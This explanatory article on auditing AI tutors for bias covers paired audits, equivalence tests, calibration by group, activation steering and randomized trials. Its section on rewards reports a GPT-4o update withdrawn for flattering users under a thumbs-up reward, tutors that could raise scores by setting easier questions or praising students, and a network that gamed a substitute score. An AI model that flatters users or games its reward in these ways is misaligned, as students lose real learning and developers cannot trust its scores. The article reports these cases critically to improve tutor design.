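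Every student had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, regardless of the algorithm's estimate of their ability. This minimum limits the harm when the algorithm underestimates a student. It also gives the developer data on how every kind of student does on hard problems. The New York colleges lacked such data for students they had kept out of the harder course.

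The paper also describes the starting estimate in two ways. The main text mentions a survey at the start of the course that covered gender and parents' education, among other things. The supplement lists only records of work, such as solving times, code edits and conversations with the chatbot. So it isn't clear whether the estimate used background. Even if it used only the records, they could include a proxy for background. One of them was a language model's rating of how well the student used the chatbot, and a student who writes hesitantly or in a second language might get a lower rating for the same understanding.

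The researchers' simulation suggests that personalising the start adds little. They scored how close each method came to the ideal difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match at every step. Their algorithm scored 0.94 when it started from a prediction about the individual student and 0.93 when it started everyone from the same spread of earlier students. The fixed sequence scored 0.58, so most of the benefit in the simulation came from responding to the student's work. The simulation used only ten test students and assumed that the researchers' model of learning was correct.

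### Training on pairs

In many tutors a language model does choose the task, or comments on essays, where no simple estimate can take over. A developer can train such a model on pairs of examples that contain the same work and differ only in the description of the student. One way is to add a penalty for treating the two differently:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda\,\big[L(h,b) - L(h,b')\big]^2$$

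The error measures how far the model's choice is from the one good teachers would make, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is very large, the model can do well by giving everyone the same level, as a worksheet does. The training data therefore also need pairs of examples in which students have the same background but give different answers, and teachers chose different tasks for them.

The best-known evidence for this method comes from outside tutoring. In 2019 Sahaj Garg and colleagues studied programs that detect abusive comments. These programs tended to rate a harmless sentence as more abusive if it mentioned gay people. A penalty of this kind made the ratings more consistent without making the programs worse at detecting abuse. Detecting abuse is a much simpler task than teaching, since the program gives one number and doesn't have to respond to what the person does next.

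Training on stated descriptions may also fail to change how a tutor responds to unstated cues. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models that spoke well of Black people when asked directly still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A developer who trains only on sentences such as "The student is Black" could produce a tutor that passes a test using the same sentences but fails one that uses dialect. The pairs should include names, dialects and topics, and the developer should reserve some cues for the test.

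### Rewarding what students can do later

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce responses that score highly. A tutor scored on how often students answer correctly can raise its score by setting easier questions, and one scored on student satisfaction can do so by praising students. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, and said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

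Students are also poor judges of how much they are learning. In a 2019 experiment in physics classes at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more when they had to work through problems themselves, but felt they had learned less.

Students' success with a tutor's help can be just as misleading. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the Taipei trial, ran an earlier experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the exam, but its users did no better there than students who had practised without a chatbot. A training method based on practice scores would have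 rewarded both chatbots highly.

A better reward is based on whether the student can solve a new problem without help some days later. The problem has to be equally hard for everyone, or the tutor can again earn its reward by setting easier problems. The reward should also count improvement, not just the final score, because a student with a private tutor at home may do well whatever the software does.

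Such a reward arrives late and many other things affect it, so developers tend to use simulated students or a substitute score. Both can go wrong. TutorRL-7B's training rewarded it partly for how often a simulated student could solve the problem after the conversation, but Zhao and colleagues found that this training moved the model's bias from some behaviours to others. In Taipei, researchers used a substitute score of 1 for choosing the right difficulty, minus a quarter of a point for each level of error. A neural network trained on this score in simulation learned to choose the hardest level every time. An audit for bias would not have caught this, because the network treated every student the same. The researchers had to add a penalty for starting at too hard a level.

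### Criticism and support in the same example

A model that learns from examples of feedback will imitate what they have in common. If the examples for English learners mostly correct grammar, the tutor will mostly correct their grammar too. For the phone-ban paragraph, a good training example would be the reply that asks for evidence and offers the glossary. The developer would then make versions of the example with different descriptions of the student, keeping the criticism word for word and changing the help only where a student had asked for it. Before the developer uses any example, a teacher should list the main weaknesses of the student's work and reject feedback that omits the most important one.

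The evidence that students benefit from this combination comes from studies of human teachers, and the results on wise feedback are mixed. Language models can learn a teaching style from examples. Google trained LearnLM on examples of good teaching, and expert raters preferred it to the model it was built on. But raters can prefer a tutor even if students don't learn more from it, and a model can learn to write the reassuring sentence without learning the judgement behind it. Borchers and Shou found that GPT-4o followed its instructions reliably but gave feedback that was too direct for good tutoring.

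### Adjusting a model's internal activity

Activation steering lets a developer change a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used this technique on six open models that were more likely to continue a message in standard English even when the user was writing in African American English.

The researchers took 7,000 pairs of tweets, each with an original in African American English and a translation into standard English, and averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two versions. This gave them a direction that corresponds to dialect. They then found the four layers of the model that mattered most for its preference and added a little of that direction to each:

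$$h' = h + \beta\, w\, \hat{v}$$

In this formula, *h* is the activity in a layer, $\hat{v}$ is the direction, *w* is the weight for that layer, and β is the overall strength.

When the context was in African American English, steering made the models choose a continuation in the same dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on matching examples raised this rate by only 6 to 12 points, and instructions in the prompt were also less effective than steering. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points.

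A second result is closer to what a tutor needs. The researchers asked each model to label both versions of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The models gave both versions the same label for 51% to 80% of tweets before steering, and for 63% to 86% afterwards. Even after steering, the most consistent model gave about one tweet in seven a different label when only the dialect had changed.

None of this involved students or essays. The study pushed models to follow a dialect, whereas a tutor should keep the same standard whichever dialect the student uses. An earlier attempt to push models towards having "no information" about the user mostly failed and sometimes made stereotyping worse, so a developer can't assume the method will work in a tutor. Removing all trace of dialect would also hide the missing "-ed" from a tutor that is supposed to teach that ending. The method needs access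 to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### A test with matched answers

None of these training methods guarantees that a tutor meets either requirement, so the finished tutor needs to be tested. A developer could start by writing 20 histories of answers to questions on linear equations, from nearly all wrong to nearly all right, and 10 descriptions of students, then having the tutor choose the next task for all 200 combinations. Comparing its choices across descriptions with the same history tests the first requirement, and comparing them across histories with the same description tests the second. The developer should also run each prompt several times, because a language model's choices vary even for the same prompt.

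The second comparison helps show how large the effect in the first one is. If one more right answer raises the next task by 0.4 of a level, and a note about low income lowers it by 0.1, the note has a quarter of the effect of a right answer, in the opposite direction. Teachers and parents can judge this ratio more easily than a bias score.

The descriptions should include both stated and unstated cues, since audits that used different cues have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. They should also combine traits, because the combined effect may be larger than the sum of the separate effects. A real enrolment record might show that a girl is from a low-income family, speaks Portuguese and has dyslexia.

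Tutors should be tested over whole conversations because small differences can build up. A hint in the second turn affects what the student tries in the third. Testers usually have another language model play the student. If that model is told to play a girl, it may write differently, and the tutor may be responding to the writing rather than to the description of the student. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their main test by giving the description only to the tutor. They also ran a version in which the tutor and the simulated student got conflicting information about gender. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps in teaching were larger when the information conflicted, so what the tutor was told seems to have had an effect apart from the student's writing.

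The simulated students in a test should also start with the same knowledge. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) used this approach to test whether adaptive reading material helped. In each of three subjects, the researchers created 50 simulated learners, each with a hidden state of knowledge, and gave identical copies of them to the adaptive and non-adaptive versions. An auditor could give copies of the same 50 learners to a tutor that believes they are rich and to one that believes they are poor.

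Testers should report results for each subject and each behaviour separately. In mathematics, the largest effects in Zhao's study were on whether the tutor broke a problem into steps and gave the student something to do next. In physics and chemistry, the effects on how the tutor worded its corrections were larger. A test that covered only mathematics, or only tone, would have missed many of these effects.

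Software can count a tutor's hints, but people should judge whether its feedback is condescending or leaves out important criticism. Two teachers could read each essay before seeing any feedback and list its main weaknesses. Someone would then have to remove clues to the student's background from the tutor's comments, such as a phrase in Spanish or a remark about learning English. Other raters would read the comments without the description of the student and record which weaknesses the comments mention and whether they talk down to the writer.

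Some raters should come from the groups in the test, since outsiders may miss the condescension. In the dialect study, three native speakers of African American English compared steered and unsteered text without knowing which was which. They flagged about 35% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones. Scoring only whether the dialect matched could have counted exaggerated text as a success.

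### Why "no bias found" is not "no bias"

Suppose a developer tests a tutor on 400 pairs of cases, with the same answers but different family incomes in each pair. On average, the tutor gives the low-income student work that is 0.05 of a level easier, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.04, so the gap is 1.25 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The difference is not significant by the usual test, and the developer might announce that the tutor is unbiased.

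But the usual test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. The developer needs to know whether they rule out a gap large enough to matter. This is the purpose of an equivalence test. The developer first decides, before seeing the results, what size of gap would be too small to worry about. Here the limit is 0.10 of a level in either direction, equivalent to giving one student in ten a task that is a full level too easy. The tutor passes only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside that limit. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the method consists of two tests, one for each limit, and each allows a 5% chance of error.)

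Here the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.02, so the tutor fails. The data are consistent with no bias, but also with a gap larger than the developer would accept. The table shows what the result would be with the same average gap but different numbers of pairs.

| Pairs | 90% interval for the gap | Significantly different from zero? | Within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.18 to 0.08 | No | No |
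| 400 | −0.12 to 0.02 | No | No |
| 1,600 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,600 pairs, the tutor passes the equivalence test because the results show that its bias is real but small. With 100 pairs, a developer using the ordinary test would find no bias but would learn almost nothing from that result. A company can therefore get a clean result from the ordinary test by running a small study. An equivalence test gives it a reason to run a large study, since more data makes a tutor with a small bias more likely to pass.

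EduFair-Bench follows the usual practice of counting a violation only when the 95% interval for an effect excludes zero. This rule is reasonable for finding problems but not for declaring a tutor fair, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a certificate. The rule also favours tutors tested on less data. Because of the cost, the researchers tested GPT-5-mini on only 30% of the questions, which still took more than 126,000 calls. Its intervals will generally be wider than those of the other tutors, so an equally large bias is less likely to count as a violation.

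The average gap can also be near zero when large effects cancel out, as may happen if a tutor gives poorer students harder algebra problems but easier geometry problems. The developer should therefore set limits for each topic as well as for the total, and look at individual pairs in which the level changed by one or more. If identical prompts produce just as many of these changes, the cause is the model's general inconsistency, which is a problem for every student.

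### Calibration by group

A paired audit uses invented students. Once real students are using the tutor, the developer can check whether it gives each group calibrated challenge. If the tutor aims for a 75% success rate, students in each group should get about 75% right. This check needs data on students' backgrounds, but the tutor doesn't need access to that data.

The success rates should come from first attempts without hints, since a group that gets more help will seem to be doing better. They should also come from many students. If 400 students each answer one question, an observed rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Twenty students answering 20 questions each provide less information, because answers from the same student tend to be alike.

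Even a tutor that works as intended will show some early difference in success rates between groups. In the earlier example, the two groups began at 79% and 70% with a tutor that ignored background. After ten answers, the same calculation gives about 77% and 73%. A much larger gap after ten answers suggests that something else is wrong, such as word problems that test reading or a profile that overrides the answers. Starting with a short diagnostic should shrink the early gap faster.

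A group's average score can be on target even when the tutor sets the wrong difficulty for most of its members. For example, half of them might answer 90% of questions correctly and the other half 60%. The developer should split each group by earlier performance and check the strong students separately.

Calibration also can't detect whether the tutor's standard for accepting work is too low, so a teacher has to re-mark a sample of the accepted work without knowing the students' backgrounds. It can't detect whether the tutor is setting work from too early in the course either, so the developer needs to report how far students in each group have progressed. Setting a few random questions from the whole range of difficulty would help with both problems, because it would show what students can do beyond the level the tutor has chosen for them.

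### Whether students learn

A tutor could pass all these tests and still teach badly. Tschiatschek and colleagues define an equitable tutor as one that teaches every skill to every student in the fewest possible exercises. The number of exercises matters because a tutor could bring everyone to the same level by assigning more practice, and the students it misjudged would spend many extra hours on it. A fair comparison between groups reports both what students learned and how long it took them.

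In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues published a randomized trial that shows why such results matter. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would have an AI assistant on their course site in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor had selected.

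Students with access got lower grades, by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses. The second difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

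These effects are hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If access harmed only the students who used it, and the same share used it in the sections with the larger effect, each user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, roughly a fall from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Either access changed something else, such as how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 in total.

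The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%. Liu and colleagues say their findings apply to the assistant as the university set it up and leave open how well a more supportive tutor would work.

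In other studies, by contrast, students who used an AI tutor scored higher. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with or without an AI tutor, and those with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. In the Arizona district that used Goblins, Barshay reports, students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. That study wasn't randomized, so the scores may be higher because keener students used Goblins more.

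The Maryland trial didn't test whether the assistant guessed which students were first-generation and expected less of them, so the result for those students doesn't show that it did. First-generation students might depend more on the discussions and quizzes that students with access to the assistant neglected. The difference might also be due to chance, since the researchers found little evidence overall that effects varied between groups. But if the university had reported only the average, the difference would have gone unnoticed. A paired audit of the assistant's answers might have found nothing wrong, because an assistant can treat students identically and still harm some more than others.

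A developer could test whether background is the cause by randomly assigning students to two versions of the same tutor, one with access to the school's enrolment record and one without. Both versions should pass the paired audit first, so that no student gets a tutor already known to set lower expectations for them. Months later, all the students would take the same exam without help, and the developer would compare the two versions' results within each background group.

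Such a trial has to be large. Under standard assumptions, a developer would need about 1,400 students for a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the gain in Taipei. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on two equally large groups takes about 5,600 students, and more if the researchers assign whole schools rather than individual students. Few trials of AI tutors come close to 5,600 students, but England could reach that number by enrolling just over 1% of the pupils its planned tutors are meant to reach.
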